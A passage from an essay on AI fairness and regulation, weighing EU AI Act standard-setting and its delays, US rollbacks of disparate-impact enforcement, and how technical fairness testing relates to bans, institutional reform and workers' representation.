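Standards bodies are poorly placed to settle questions of justice. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that they address fundamental rights and ethics only in non-binding reports, partly because people doubt the bodies' democratic legitimacy. They also charge for access to standards and may represent large companies better than citizens or small firms.

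The EU has begun to respond. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a 27 November request for more openness. In October the Commission had proposed faster standard-setting and wider participation for smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Including more small firms in standard-setting would reduce the dominance of large ones, but would not by itself give patients or job applicants a say.

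Defenders of standards can reply that inspectors need criteria to apply. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes cited standards as part of the legal infrastructure for market surveillance and the courts. Without them, a regulator and a company could argue for years about what "appropriate" means.

The EU's experience supports this reply but also shows the risk of relying on standards. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the EU had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, according to *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, so applicants are still waiting for a legal protection.

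### Repair now or reform later?

Technical repairs can help people long before structural reform does. The three companies in the *Gender Shades* audit released better software within months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its main rules for hiring software will not apply until December 2027, and job applicants who face a biased model before then need the repair. But law can move faster when few people defend a practice. The ninth prohibition took effect less than six months after Parliament approved it.

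AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also have no democratic mandate to reorganise society by setting wages or redesigning the welfare system, and many critics of corporate power would be alarmed if they tried. This is a strong objection to asking companies to lead structural reform, but a much weaker one to the measures above, most of which come from legislatures, courts and workers' representatives. Companies would mainly have to comply with these measures and not lobby to weaken them.

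### The attack on fairness work in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. Under these rules, an employment practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a group without adequate justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. That July, the government's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the federal framework for managing AI risks. In a December order, Trump criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy.

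Supporters of these changes argue that a gap between groups does not prove discrimination, and that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to select people by race or sex. The first point is correct, and Weerts makes a similar one about fairness methods. But disparate-impact law does not treat every gap as illegal. The gap between the hiring model's two shortlists fails the four-fifths guideline. Rejected applicants could use this gap as initial evidence, and the employer would then have to show that its selection criteria were necessary for the job.

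In this procedure, a simple metric leads people to examine an employer's practices, which critics of technical fixes say metrics fail to do. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so applicants can still sue, but without help from federal agencies they have to find the lawyers, money and statistics themselves.

Critics who dismiss all fairness testing as ethics washing may help people who want neither tests nor structural reform. Nothing suggests that these critics' writing caused the change in American policy, which is also hostile to structural accounts of racism. But abolishing a bias test does not give applicants a union, a works council or better schools. Critics can avoid this risk by stating which protection should replace a metric and supporting the metric's use until the replacement exists.

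### Reforming institutions or protecting them

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for institutional reform on different grounds. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They disagree both with those who expect superintelligence to remove this limit and with those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

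Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They think many people end their analysis there, when the next question should be whether regulators can make testing faster and more efficient. They also call for a range of defences against AI's risks. Alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, is only one of these defences, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected.

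Critics of technical fixes would agree that improving the model is not enough. But Kapoor and colleagues also warn against making the status quo a goal in itself, and give bans on AI legal advice as an example. According to McKeown's figures, most tenants in American housing courts have no lawyer. A ban would protect tenants from bad AI advice, but it could also leave someone like Young's Sandy with no advice at all. Critics who believe existing institutions are unjust have a particular reason to heed this warning.

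People proposing institutional reforms still need to ask the critics' question about who gains power. A faster drug trial could bring a cure to patients sooner, but it could also give a drug company more freedom to sell something that doesn't work. The article announces a new research organisation, STABL, and sets out an agenda. It does not test whether particular reforms work, although STABL plans to measure benefits and harms.

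### Where technical work fits

Prohibitions compete most directly with technical work, because improving a system is pointless if nobody may use it, and a more accurate system can weaken political support for a ban. Hassein's objection to facial recognition therefore conflicts with efforts to improve it, and a legislature has to choose between banning the technology and improving it for each use.

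Most of the other measures are compatible with technical work, and some depend on it. Google can't safely share search data with competitors unless engineers protect its users' privacy. A tool that blurs violent images reduces the harm to moderators while their union negotiates pay. Automating the labelling is less compatible with labour rights because it can eliminate the union members' jobs.

Participation is compatible with fairness metrics as long as a good score isn't enough to get a system approved. A German employer could show its works council that a hiring model has equal error rates, and the council could still object to selection guidelines that rely on it. If they failed to agree, a conciliation committee would decide.
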